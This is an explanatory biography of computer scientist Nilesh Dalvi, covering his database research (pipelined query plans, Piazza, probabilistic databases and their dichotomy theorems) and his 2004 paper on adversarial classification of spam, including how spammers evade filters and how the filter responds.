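# Nilesh Dalvi: from probabilistic databases and "Adversarial Classification" to industry

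## Education and first research, 2001 to 2003

Nilesh Dalvi is a computer scientist who mainly researches databases, especially those whose facts are uncertain. He is also the first author of "Adversarial Classification" (2004), an AI security paper from his time as a doctoral student that treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts the paper among the early known evasion attacks, which alter an item so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it. In its short history of such attacks, NIST cites only one older work, from 1988, and dates the discovery of an effective method against neural networks to 2013.

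His career in dates:

- 2001: a bachelor's degree from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, according to the speaker biography for a talk by Dalvi, *Managing Uncertainty Using Probabilistic Databases*.
- 2007: a PhD from the University of Washington, where Dan Suciu was his adviser. Jobs at Yahoo! Research and Facebook followed, as UW CSE, the university's computer science department, reported in 2014.
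- 2008: runner-up for the dissertation award of SIGMOD, the main professional body for database research, according to the University of Washington's *Dan Suciu's Short Bio*.
- December 2013: the founding of Trooly, a company that helped online services screen their users. Quartz names Dalvi as one of three founders and as chief science officer.
- June 2017: the sale of Trooly to Airbnb, which Vanian (2017) reported in *Airbnb to Buy a Startup That Does Background Checks*.
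- After 2017: head of Airbnb's Trust Infrastructure group, chief technology officer of Fiddler AI, and now software engineer at Glean, according to an undated biography from Glean.

### Tables, joins and classifiers

A relational database keeps its facts in tables. Each row of a table is a tuple and records one fact. A University of Washington lecture on data storage uses a table of suppliers and a table of what they supply. Cut down to three columns each, and with invented contents, they might look like this:

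| sid | sname | scity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acme | Seattle |
| 2 | Birch | Portland |

| sid | pno | quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 |

A query is a question about the tables, such as "which suppliers in Seattle ship part 7?" Answering this one requires both tables, since the cities are in the first and the part numbers are in the second. The database joins them by pairing each supplier tuple with every supply tuple that has the same sid. Here the join has three tuples, the first of which is (1, Acme, Seattle, 7, 10). The database then keeps the tuples with Seattle and part 7, which leaves Acme. One way to compute a join, called a merge join, is to sort both tables on sid and read through them together.

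A classifier is a program that assigns an item to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. Its builders usually start with messages that people have labelled, and a training procedure estimates from these how strongly each feature, such as the word "free", indicates spam. The classifiers that NIST mentions in connection with the 2004 paper are linear, meaning that they add up the weights of the features in a message and mark it as spam if the total passes a threshold.

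### IIT Bombay and the pipelining paper

The two earliest papers on Dalvi's page in dblp, the standard computer science bibliography (*Nilesh N. Dalvi*), date from 2001, the year he graduated. One is about computer graphics. The other, *Pipelining in Multi-Query Optimization* (2001), is his first database paper. He wrote it with Sumit Sanghai, Prasan Roy and S. Sudarshan, and it appeared at PODS, a conference on database theory. Sanghai also co-wrote "Adversarial Classification" with him three years later.

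The paper is about batches of queries that overlap. Suppose one user wants every shipment from a Seattle supplier and another wants every shipment of exactly 10 units, with the supplier's name. Both queries need the join of the two tables above. The paper's own example has the same structure, with tables A and B. The database could compute the join twice, or it could compute it once, write the result to disk and read it back for each query, which is called materialising. If writing the result takes time *W* and reading it takes time *R*, materialising adds *W* + 2*R* to the time for the join itself. The database could instead pass each tuple of the join to both queries as soon as it is produced, without writing anything to disk. This is called pipelining, and it saves the whole *W* + 2*R*. Earlier methods for planning a batch of queries together assumed that every shared result would go to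 disk.

Some plans get stuck if everything is pipelined. Dalvi and his co-authors give the example of two tables, A and B, that each feed two merge joins, J1 and J2. A filter lets very few A tuples through to J1. J1 has little to match, so it stops reading B tuples, while J2 gets plenty of A tuples and keeps reading from B. B must keep each tuple in its memory buffer until both joins have read it, so the buffer fills up with tuples that J1 has not read. J2 then gets no more tuples from B and stops reading from A, whose buffer fills up too. J1 is still waiting for its next A tuple, so neither join can continue.

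The main theorem gives an exact test for whether a plan avoids this. It treats the plan as a graph in which each operation is a node and an arrow runs from each producer to each of its consumers, labelled "pipelined" or "materialised". A loop is any closed path in the graph, whichever way its arrows point. The plan can always run in limited memory if and only if every loop contains two materialised arrows that point opposite ways around it.

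Leaving out the filters, the stuck plan has one loop, from A to J1 to B to J2 and back to A, and none of the loop's arrows is materialised. Writing A to disk for both joins fixes the plan, because the arrows from A to J1 and from A to J2 point opposite ways around the loop. A finishes first, and each join then reads it from disk at its own pace.

Materialising A to J1 and B to J2 would not help, even though that is also two arrows. With a materialised arrow, the producer finishes before the consumer starts, while with a pipelined arrow the two run together. So A would finish before J1 starts, J1 would run alongside B, B would finish before J2 starts, and J2 would run alongside A, which is impossible because A would have to finish before it began.

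That argument shows why a plan needs the condition, and a counting argument shows that the condition is also enough. When it holds, the operations connected by pipelined arrows form groups without loops, and a loop-free group of *n* operations has only *n* − 1 arrows. Every blocked operation is waiting on an arrow, and no two can be waiting on the same one, because if J1 is waiting for B, then B is not also waiting for J1. At most *n* − 1 of the *n* operations can therefore be blocked, so at least one can always proceed.

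Checking whether a plan meets the condition is quick. Finding the plan that meets it with the least disk traffic is NP-hard, even if every arrow would add the same amount of traffic, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as plans grow. Dalvi and his co-authors therefore use a greedy method. It picks the arrow where pipelining would save the most disk traffic, merges the two operations at its ends into one, and repeats until no permissible merge remains.

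They tried the method on batches of one to five queries from TPCD, a standard benchmark, with one gigabyte of data. The estimated cost was 13% to 35% lower than with the same optimiser without pipelining. It was 32% to 50% lower when they first let the optimiser choose its plan as if all sharing were free. Because this second approach can produce plans worse than no sharing at all, they advise running both and keeping the plan with the lower estimated cost.

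All of these percentages come from a cost model. Dalvi and his coauthors measured no running times because they had no database engine in which they could control pipelining. The theorem is the firmer part of the paper because it does not depend on such an engine. A longer version of the paper appeared in a journal in 2003.

### The Washington database group and Piazza

The database group that Dalvi joined for his doctorate was a few years old. *The Database Group at the University of Washington*, by Balazinska, Howe and Suciu, dates it to 1998, when the department hired Alon Halevy. Suciu joined in 2000, after a PhD at the University of Pennsylvania and a post at AT&T Labs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Dan Suciu*.

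*The Piazza Peer Data Management Project*, by Tatarinov, Ives and eight colleagues, including Halevy, Suciu and Dalvi, appeared in SIGMOD Record in September 2003. It is an overview of a joint project on sharing data between independent databases. Such sharing is difficult because each database has its own schema, that is, its own choice of tables and columns. The usual remedy was to design one central schema and translate every source into it, which becomes unworkable when there are very many sources and nobody in charge. In Piazza, each participant, or peer, keeps its own schema and writes a mapping to one or two similar peers. The system follows chains of these mappings, so a query in one peer's terms can fetch data from peers it has no direct mapping to.

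The paper's example includes database researchers at Washington, Stanford, Berkeley and Pennsylvania, and a fifth peer, DB-Projects, that stores no data and only mediates. The five peers start as two separate networks. Adding one mapping between Stanford and Washington lets a query at any peer reach the data of all the others.

A mapping is a statement that two queries have the same answer, or that one answer includes the other. For instance, DB-Projects has a single table of project names and members, while Washington keeps its members in one table and its project names in another. The mapping between them is that the DB-Projects table equals the join of the two Washington tables on the project number. Piazza builds its mappings from conjunctive queries, which test whether facts exist that satisfy several conditions joined by "and". Conjunctive queries are also central to Dalvi's later doctoral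 research on probabilistic databases.

The project used machine learning to help people write the mappings. One of its tools trains a classifier for each column it has seen before and treats two columns as similar if the classifiers can't tell them apart. For another tool, the Piazza paper cites a 2001 paper by Doan, Domingos and Halevy. Pedro Domingos, the second author of "Adversarial Classification", had therefore published with Halevy, the head of the database group, before he wrote with Dalvi. The Piazza paper does not connect Dalvi to this part of the project.

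Dalvi's contribution was probably the index. The Piazza paper does not specify what each of its ten authors contributed, but its section on searching describes the same design as *Indexing Heterogeneous Data*, a technical report by Dalvi and Suciu dated 27 September 2003. The index identifies which peers hold relevant data, so that queries need not be sent to all of them. Each peer uploads summaries of its data, at whatever level of detail it chooses. For example, one summary in the paper covers tuberculosis patients aged 50 to 70 whose names begin with "Por".

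This is hard for queries with several conditions, because each condition alone may match many objects. Dalvi and Suciu give the example of searching a public database of about 260,000 protein entries for those with a given year, author, journal and type of feature. The rarest condition matches 35,004 entries, but only 43 entries match all four. A commercial database system needed 304,453 disk reads to answer the query with joins, while looking up the rarest condition and checking each match would have taken a little over 35,000.

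Their solution is to compute the answers to some queries in advance. The index has one table for single conditions, one for pairs, one for triples and so on. To answer a query with four conditions, the system looks in the table for four, then tries the first three conditions, then the first two, until it finds a stored combination, and finally discards any false matches. Storing every combination would take far too much space, so the index stores one only if the next shorter stored combination would return too many objects, meaning more than both a fixed number *S* and (1 + ε) times the number of true answers. The administrator chooses *S* and ε. A query with *n* true answers therefore needs at most the larger of *S* and (1 + ε)*n* disk reads, plus a negligible number more.

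The protein query took five disk reads, which is close to the best possible case because the index already held the answer to exactly that combination of four conditions. Still, across the test queries on the protein data, the join method needed around 9,000 times as many disk reads as the index. A smaller *S* gives a tighter guarantee but usually a bigger index, and the authors considered the index impractical to build on the protein data for very small values of *S*.

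Every mapping in Piazza was either right or wrong. Tatarinov and colleagues listed a probabilistic version of the mapping language as future work, and they expected the hard part to be answering queries fast enough. The following year, Dalvi and Suciu published their first paper on probabilistic databases, which was about evaluating queries efficiently.

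## The 2004 paper on adversarial classification

Dalvi's other paper of 2004, *Adversarial Classification*, written with Domingos and colleagues, worked out how a spam filter should respond to a spammer who knows how the filter works. It had little to do with databases and appeared in August at KDD, a data mining conference held that year in Seattle.

Dalvi and his colleagues objected that nearly all methods for learning from data assume that the data will not change in response to the method. Spam filters based on word statistics worked well at first, but spammers responded by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Engineers adjusted the filters, spammers found new tricks, and every round took human effort, part of which Dalvi and his colleagues wanted to automate. Methods for following gradual changes in data already existed, but they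 did not treat the changes as a response to the filter.

### How a database student came to co-author it

The five authors were Dalvi, Pedro Domingos, Mausam (who publishes under one name), Sumit Sanghai and Deepak Verma, all in the University of Washington's computer science department. None of them seems to have published an account of how the paper began. The most likely link between Dalvi and Domingos is Sanghai, who had been Dalvi's co-author since Bombay and also published separately with Domingos.

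The paper's subject probably came from Domingos, the only professor who worked on it. The paper combines naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier, with cost-sensitive learning, in which some mistakes count more than others. Domingos had published on both in the 1990s, and the paper cites that research.

"Adversarial Classification" could have started as a course project. Domingos taught a graduate data mining course in autumn 2003, and according to the course page, the University of Washington's *CSE 546* (2003), students were graded on a project and could propose their own topic. The paper came out the following August, so the timing fits. However, students worked alone or in pairs, whereas the paper has four student authors, and the page doesn't mention the paper or any of them.

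Dalvi was probably also reading about security that autumn. Halevy and Suciu ran a database seminar on the subject, and its schedule, the University of Washington's *CSE 590DB* (2003), lists a "Nilesh" presenting on access control on 21 October. This is weak evidence about the paper, since the seminar covered privacy, encryption and access control but had no session on spam.

The five names are in alphabetical order, so Dalvi's place as first author doesn't show that he contributed most. Domingos lists none of the four students among his PhD students. Domingos's $40,000 Sloan Research Fellowship, awarded in 2003, paid for part of the work. He also lists $80,000 from Google in 2004 for "Adversarial Classification", but the paper's acknowledgements mention only the Sloan money, so Google may have been paying for a continuation. In November 2004, he gave a talk of the same title on the paper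 at New York University (Domingos, 2004).

### The players and what they want

In the paper's game, the filter gets a utility, or payoff, for each message it classifies. In the experiments, this was 1 for a correct decision, −1 for letting spam through and −10 for blocking a legitimate message. Dalvi and colleagues also tried −100 and −1,000 for the last of these, since losing a legitimate email is much worse than seeing another spam.

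The spammer gets 20 for each spam that reaches a reader and nothing for one that doesn't, but every change to a message has a cost, such as 1 for adding a word. The spammer will therefore change a message only if the cheapest disguise costs less than 20. In this model, the spammer can change only spam, and only after training, so the filter learns from unaltered examples.

The framework can also include the cost of measuring each feature. This cost would matter in counter-terrorism, where a measurement can require staff and expensive equipment, but it is almost zero when a filter checks whether an email contains a word. The experiments therefore did not test this part of the framework.

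Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists in a restricted version of the game, where each possible change either costs one unit or is impossible, but they omit the proof for lack of space. In general, finding an equilibrium is infeasible because there are too many strategies. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2^*n* possible messages, and a filter can block or pass each of them, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible filters. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which they considered highly unrealistic for spammers.

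Dalvi and his coauthors settled for analyzing one move by each side. The builder trains an ordinary spam filter, the spammer finds the best way around it, and the builder then works out the best reply.

### Naive Bayes and the cheapest disguise

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes. It estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail by counting training messages, and then treats the words as independent of each other. That is the "naive" part, since real words tend to occur together. Independence means that the evidence from different words simply adds up on a logarithmic scale:

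log odds of spam = ln(*P*(spam) / *P*(legitimate)) + the sum over features of ln(*P*(feature | spam) / *P*(feature | legitimate))

If "free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, its presence adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the total. Words more common in legitimate mail lower it.

The utilities determine how high the total must be before the filter blocks a message. If a message is spam with probability *p*, blocking it has an expected utility of *p* − 10(1 − *p*), and passing it has an expected utility of (1 − *p*) − *p*. Blocking is better when *p*/(1 − *p*) is more than 11/2, so the threshold for the log odds is ln(11/2), or about 1.70. The filter therefore blocks a message only if the probability that it is spam is above about 85%.

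Suppose a spam message has log odds of 4.70, and the spammer must lower them by 3.0 to get it through (the numbers are invented). The best words available lower the log odds by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8, and each costs 1 to add. The first two lower them by only 2.4, but all three lower them by 3.2, to 1.50. The spammer adds all three, because the disguise costs 3 and gains 20. The filter still rates the message as four and a half times as likely to be spam as not, but that isn't enough to risk blocking a real email.

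In general, the spammer has to solve an integer program, that is, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. Give every possible change *j* a variable *δ*ⱼ, which is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

minimise Σ costⱼ × *δ*ⱼ, subject to Σ dropⱼ × *δ*ⱼ ≥ the gap to the threshold,

with at most one new value for each feature. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag with the best combination of items, and it is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues get around this by rounding the log odds to small steps. A program can then build up the cheapest way to achieve each total drop, one feature at a time, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the gap times the number of possible feature values. Finer steps make the answer as precise as one likes.

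Some messages don't need the calculation. If no word lowers the log odds by more than 1.4 per unit of cost, a spammer with a budget of 20 can lower them by at most 28, so the spammer leaves any message more than 28 above the threshold unchanged. When every added word costs the same, the spammer can start with the words that lower the log odds most and keep adding until the message passes.

### The filter's reply

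The builder can run the same calculation and predict what the spammer will do. Of all the probabilities in naive Bayes, the spammer affects only one, which is how likely a given message is to arrive as spam. The new filter replaces it with

*P*ₐ(*x*′ | spam) = the sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every original *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′

To continue the example, suppose that the filter receives the disguised message with log odds of 1.50, and that each of the three added words occurs in 5% of ordinary spam. A spam without one of these words is 19 times as likely as the same spam with it. The spammer would have turned seven originals into this message: three that lack one of the words, three that lack two and one that lacks all three. Relative to the probability of the message itself, the combined probabilities of these three groups are 3 × 19, 3 × 361 and 6,859. Adding 1 for the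 possibility that the spammer wrote the message unaltered gives 8,000. The odds of spam therefore rise from 4.5 to 1 to about 36,000 to 1, and the filter blocks the message.

A legitimate email from a colleague could contain the same three words. Suppose its log odds of being spam are −5. Without the three words they would be −1.8, still far below the threshold, so no spammer would have needed to add anything. The classifier therefore has no disguised spam to count and lets the email through as before.

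Finding all the originals can take exponential time. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if a message is the cheapest disguise for some original, it is also the cheapest disguise for any version of that original in which the spammer has already made some of the changes. The program can therefore start with originals that differ from the message in a single feature and use them to put lower and upper bounds on the sum. In the example, the lower bound counts only the message itself and the three originals that lack one word. This gives a sum of 58 rather than 8,000, but still raises the odds to about 260 to 1. Dalvi and colleagues found that the lower bound worked well enough in practice.

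### What happened in the tests

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. The simulated spammer had three methods. One was to add up to 20 words, and another was to add up to 200 characters' worth of words. The third was to replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, which keeps the meaning of the sales pitch. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the filters let through this many of the 481 spam messages:

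| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words, equal cost | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, cost by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam defeated naive Bayes completely, but the adversary-aware filter missed only about as many messages as naive Bayes had missed with no attack. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter, and about a third of the spam still got through.

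Naive Bayes blocked two legitimate messages in every row. The adversary-aware filter blocked none when the spammer added words and one when the spammer used synonyms, though differences of one or two messages in 2,412 don't mean much. When the penalty was 1,000, the adversary-aware filter blocked no legitimate mail but missed 164 spam messages with added words and 229 with synonyms.

On a second collection, in which 789 of 1,431 emails were spam, the attacks pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero. The filter had become useless there, though using no filter would have done no better. The adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam.

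These results are less impressive than they look, because the simulated spammer used exactly the strategy built into the filter. The formula makes it easy to construct spammers who behave differently, such as one who never disguises messages. A rational spammer would always disguise the original spam in the example, at 4.70, so the formula gives it a probability of zero of arriving unchanged, and the new filter lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this also stops the filter from blocking legitimate messages that look like undisguised spam, but they did not test a spammer who leaves messages unchanged.

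Another spammer could add more words than necessary. If two further words lower the log odds by 0.7 and 0.6, the example drops to 0.20. Removing any one of the five added words would still leave the message below 1.70, so it is not the lowest-cost disguise for anything, and the filter passes it if it contains no stronger innocent words. The spammer's cost is 5 instead of 3, out of a gain of 20. The experiments show that the reply works against the predicted attack, but they give little reason to expect it to work against a spammer who deviates slightly.

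Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides continue for more rounds on Ling-Spam, with the same cost for every added word. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model, and the filter then adapted. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its utility kept alternating between two values. This happened because the innocent words the spammer prefers become common in spam, so the next model no longer treats them as innocent. The spammer then drops them, they become rare in spam again, and one round later they are useful again.

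*Adversarial Classification* left open what a stable outcome of the game would look like and how to handle several spammers at once or other types of classifier. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton later investigated whether such a game can reach an equilibrium. Dalvi and his co-authors did not expect to remove people from the process, and wrote that complete automation "will never be possible".

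### The objection about perfect knowledge

The best-known criticism is in Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), which called it "unrealistic" to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Real spammers have to find out how a filter works through observation and experiment.

The criticism came from researchers with ties to the 2004 paper. Lowd (2017) names Domingos as adviser for a doctorate begun at Washington in 2003, and "Adversarial Classification" acknowledges Lowd's comments on a draft. Lowd and Meek thank Mausam in their own paper. In *Research*, Lowd traces the work to a summer spent with Meek at Microsoft Research in 2004.

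Dalvi and colleagues had partly conceded the point in advance. They defended the assumption as standard in game theory. They agreed that it was unlikely to hold in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess at the other's costs and payoffs. They listed imprecise knowledge as a subject for future research.

Lowd and Meek replaced the assumption with test messages. Their spammer has one spam that the filter blocks, one legitimate message that it passes, and an account behind the filter for receiving test messages. The spammer starts from the legitimate message and makes it more like the spam, removing one difference at a time or replacing two differences with a single new one, as long as the result still gets through. Lowd and Meek prove that if all changes count equally, the final message requires at most twice the minimum number of changes to the spam, and the number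 of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of features.

They tried this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise required at most 17% more changes than the best possible one, and it never required more than 50% extra. Against naive Bayes, a spammer who chose from 1,000 common words needed a median of about 25,000 test messages, and 16% of the runs against naive Bayes failed because the spammer never found a first word that made a difference.

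The objection is right about how spammers learn, but it hardly weakens the 2004 paper's account of the attack, because a patient spammer without inside knowledge can do nearly as well as one with it. Assuming perfect knowledge is also useful in security research, and Biggio and Roli recommend it in *Wild Patterns* as a way to measure the worst case. The assumption is a much bigger problem for the defence, which depends on predicting which disguise the spammer will choose. A rough guess about the spammer's costs may lead the filter to predict the wrong one.

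### Was it the first?

Biggio and Roli wrote in 2018 that, to the best of their knowledge, the "very first, seminal work" on adversarial machine learning dates from 2004. They credited Dalvi and colleagues, followed immediately by Lowd and Meek. They were arguing against a common belief that the field began in 2014, when researchers were showing that tiny changes to an image could fool deep neural networks.

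Taken literally, the claim is too strong. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, seven months before KDD, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a spam, which is essentially the word-adding attack. Biggio and Roli themselves mention an even earlier attack, in which Matsumoto and colleagues used fake fingerprints to fool biometric systems. Spammers had been adding innocent words before any of this, as the 2004 paper says in its introduction.

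Dalvi and colleagues claimed less for themselves. They wrote that other researchers had already noticed adversaries who adapt, but that nobody, to their knowledge, had developed a systematic approach. Graham-Cumming's work doesn't contradict that claim, because he demonstrated an attack, while the KDD paper gave both sides explicit costs, computed the spammer's best move and derived a defence from it. In 2025 NIST more cautiously placed the paper among the early known evasion attacks. That description is easier to defend than "very first", but it leaves out the defence, which was the paper's main aim.

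## Probabilistic databases with Dan Suciu, 2004 to 2012

Dalvi and Suciu published their first paper on databases with uncertain facts in 2004, the same year as "Adversarial Classification". They published the full proof of their main theorem in 2012. The theorem separates queries whose probabilities a computer can calculate quickly from those for which no fast method is likely to exist.

An ordinary database either contains a fact or doesn't. The University of Washington's *Management of Probabilistic Data*, which describes a project Suciu led, gives several reasons why this can be too strict. Programs that extract facts make mistakes. Sources may describe the same item differently or contradict each other, and the software that matches their records is imprecise. Sensor readings are inherently uncertain.

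In *Efficient Query Evaluation on Probabilistic Databases* (2004), Dalvi and Suciu were mainly interested in users who don't know exactly what they are looking for. In an ordinary database, one misspelled name can lead to an empty answer. Their system gave each tuple a probability based on how closely it matched the query. They searched a film database for a director like "Copolla", a title like "rain man" and a year around 1995. The top result was Coppola's *The Rainmaker* (1997), with a probability of 0.110, and Levinson's *Rain Man* (1988) came third, with 0.077. These probabilities are useful for ranking, but they aren't real estimates of the chance that a film is the right one, because the system calculated them from a bell curve whose width Dalvi and Suciu had fixed in advance.

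### Possible worlds

In a probabilistic database, each tuple has a probability of being true. Dalvi and Suciu's main theorems assume that the tuples are independent, so that finding out whether one is true doesn't change the probabilities of the others. This is a strong assumption. It fails, for instance, when a program extracts two birthplaces for the same person, since at most one can be right.

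A possible world is any ordinary database that the probabilistic database could turn out to be. A world's probability is the product of *p* for every tuple it contains and 1 − *p* for every tuple it lacks. A query's probability is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true.

Suppose that table S lists suppliers in Seattle and table T lists which supplier ships which part. S contains supplier a with probability 0.5. T contains (a, b1) with probability 0.4 and (a, b2) with probability 0.5. The query is whether any supplier in S also appears in T. There are eight possible worlds, and the query is true in three of them:

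| Tuples in the world | Probability |
|---|---|
| S(a), T(a, b1), T(a, b2) | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| S(a), T(a, b1) | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| S(a), T(a, b2) | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

The answer is therefore 0.35. A shorter calculation gives the same result. S(a) and at least one of the two T tuples must be true, so the probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35. Shortcuts like this are essential because 100 uncertain tuples have more than 10^30 possible worlds.

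### Safe plans

A database answers a query by carrying out a plan, which is a series of operations on tables. In a join, the probability of each pair of rows is the product of their probabilities. A projection drops columns and merges any rows that have become identical. The merged row is true if at least one of the original rows is true, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)… if the rows are independent.

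If the database joins S and T first, it gets a row for b1 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and a row for b2 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Merging them as if they were independent gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.40. This is wrong because both rows are false whenever S(a) is false.

The database could instead merge the two T tuples first, which gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and then join the result with S, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. This plan is safe, meaning it gives the right answer whatever tuples and probabilities the tables contain.

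Dalvi and Suciu found a simple test for safety. As long as the query uses each table only once, multiplying probabilities in a join is correct, so only projections can produce wrong probabilities. A projection is safe if no uncertain tuple can contribute to more than one of the rows it merges. In the example, S(a) contributes to two rows if the join comes first, but to only one if the T tuples are merged into one row before the join.

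Their algorithm builds a plan backwards from the final result. It looks for a column that the plan can safely drop last, then for one to drop just before that, and so on. When it finds none, it tries to split the query into two parts that the plan can join at that point. If that also fails, the query has no safe plan.

In 1997, Fuhr and Rölleke had already found a way to get correct answers by attaching to each row a logical formula that records which tuples the row depends on. But the formula can become about as large as the database, and computing its probability can take exponential time. A safe plan needs only one number per row, and an ordinary database engine can run it.

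Dalvi and Suciu tested their method on ten queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark, with 0.1 gigabytes of data. They made every condition approximate and misspelled the search terms or made them vague, for example changing "PROMO PLATED GREEN" to "GREEN PLATE". None of the altered queries returned anything with exact matching. Eight of the ten had safe plans, and the other two would have had them if some of their conditions had stayed exact. Comparing strings took most of the running time.

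Database software usually leaves projections until the end. This was safe for three of the eight queries, and the errors were negligible for two more. The other three had large errors, averaging 150% in one query. For one query, the usual plan's top 10 missed 80% of the correct tuples, and its top 50 or 100 missed about half. Ignoring whether a plan is safe can therefore badly distort a ranking, though ten altered queries from one benchmark can't show how common safe plans are in practice.

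### A query with no safe plan

The standard example of a query without a safe plan is R(x), S(x,y), T(y), where the commas mean "and". If R lists approved suppliers, S lists which supplier ships which part, and T lists the parts in demand, the query is true if an approved supplier ships a part in demand.

Suppose there are two suppliers, a1 and a2, each approved with probability 0.5, and two parts, b1 and b2, each in demand with probability 0.5. Supplier a1 certainly ships both parts, and a2 certainly ships only b2. One way to calculate the probability that some approved supplier ships a part in demand is to start with the suppliers. Supplier a1 ships at least one part in demand with probability 0.75, and a2 does so with probability 0.5. Multiplying each by the chance of approval gives 0.375 and 0.25, and combining these as if they were independent gives about 0.53. The correct answer is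 0.5, because both suppliers' results depend on whether b2 is in demand and so are not independent. Starting with the parts also fails, because both parts' results depend on whether a1 is approved.

No cleverer method is likely to work on large tables. The example has 16 equally likely possible worlds, so multiplying the correct probability by 16 gives the number of worlds in which the query is true, which is 8. Any method for computing the probability can therefore also count these worlds. Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that this kind of counting is #P-complete.

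#P is a class of counting problems. In each of them, it is easy to check whether something is a solution, and the task is to count all the solutions. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding a single solution can still be easy. In the example, approving a1 and having b1 in demand is enough.

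Grädel, Gurevich and Hirsch had shown in 1998 that queries of this kind could be hard. Dalvi and Suciu classified every conjunctive query that uses each table at most once. Such a query is #P-complete if it contains the pattern R(x), S(x,y), T(y), possibly with additional columns and conditions, and *x* and *y* are not part of the output. Otherwise it has a safe plan, which their algorithm finds.

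For hard queries, Dalvi and Suciu suggested estimating the probability by random simulation. If an answer comes from *n* joined rows, then (4*n*/*ε*²) ln(2/*δ*) trials are enough to keep the chance of an error larger than *ε* below *δ*. With 10 rows, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives about 14,800 trials per answer. Picking the plan with the smallest expected error takes less computation. This did better than the usual plan on the two unsafe benchmark queries, but they acknowledged that two queries were too few to judge by.

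### MystiQ

*MYSTIQ* (2005), by Boulos, Dalvi and colleagues, presented a prototype for finding answers in large numbers of imperfect data sources. If a query used each table only once, MystiQ checked for a safe plan and ran a simulation if there was none. Dalvi and Suciu reported in *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures* (2007) that safe plans took seconds and simulations took minutes.

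According to a project description on a Purdue University site, MystiQ worked with the existing database systems Postgres, SQL Server and DB2. It could also focus its simulations on finding the most probable answers, which avoided computing precise estimates for answers that users wouldn't look at.

MystiQ had no fast exact method for queries that use the same table twice. Dalvi and Suciu wrote the 2007 paper partly because they wanted to speed up these queries.

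### The dichotomy theorems

A dichotomy theorem states that every problem of a certain kind is either easy or hard, with nothing in between. Here "easy" means that the running time is at most polynomial in the size of the database, for a fixed query. Dalvi and Suciu extended their theorem in stages:

| Year | Queries covered | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Conjunctive queries that use each table at most once | Sketched, with details in a technical report |
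| 2007 | All conjunctive queries | Had gaps, which the authors acknowledged in 2012 |
| 2010 | Unions of conjunctive queries | Hardest part left to a separate paper |
| 2012 | Unions of conjunctive queries | Complete |

Using a table twice in a query makes the problem much harder. For example, if R is a table of flights that may be cancelled independently of each other, the query R(x,y), R(y,z) is true if any journey of two flights is possible. This query doesn't contain the pattern from 2004, but it is #P-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in #P. The chances of a connection at each airport can't simply be combined, because they are not independent. A flight from Athens to Berlin could be the second flight of a journey through Athens or the first flight of a journey through Berlin.

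In their 2007 paper, Dalvi and Suciu called this kind of conflict an inversion and gave a fast algorithm for queries without one. Some queries with inversions are also easy, because the difficult parts of the calculation cancel out. They gave a rule for recognising these cases and stated that all other queries with inversions were #P-complete.

They later found that the rule was too loose. In an appendix to their 2012 article, they give two hard queries that the 2007 algorithm would have classed as easy. They also explain that they couldn't close some gaps in the original proof and had to start again. The theorem itself is correct, since it follows from the 2012 result. With a stricter rule, the 2007 algorithm never gives a wrong probability, but in 2012 they still didn't know whether it could handle every easy query with tables of three or more columns.

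The new approach first appeared in *Computing Query Probability with Incidence Algebras* (Dalvi, Schnaitter and Suciu, 2010). It covers unions, which are conjunctive queries connected by "or". The algorithm is simpler, though the problem sounds harder, because even a single conjunctive query can break down into parts that contain "or".

The tables of suppliers and parts can illustrate the main idea. Consider four statements:

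- A: some supplier is approved.
- B: some part is in demand.
- C: some approved supplier ships something.
- D: some supplier ships a part that is in demand.

The query "C or D" is #P-hard. Surprisingly, "C or D or (A and B)" is easy. C can be true only if A is true, and D can be true only if B is true, so the longer query is equivalent to "(A or D) and (B or C)". Its probability is

*P*(A or D) + *P*(B or C) − *P*(A or B).

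Each term is easy to compute. For example, A depends only on the approvals and D only on the shipments and the demand, so A and D are independent. D also has a safe plan.

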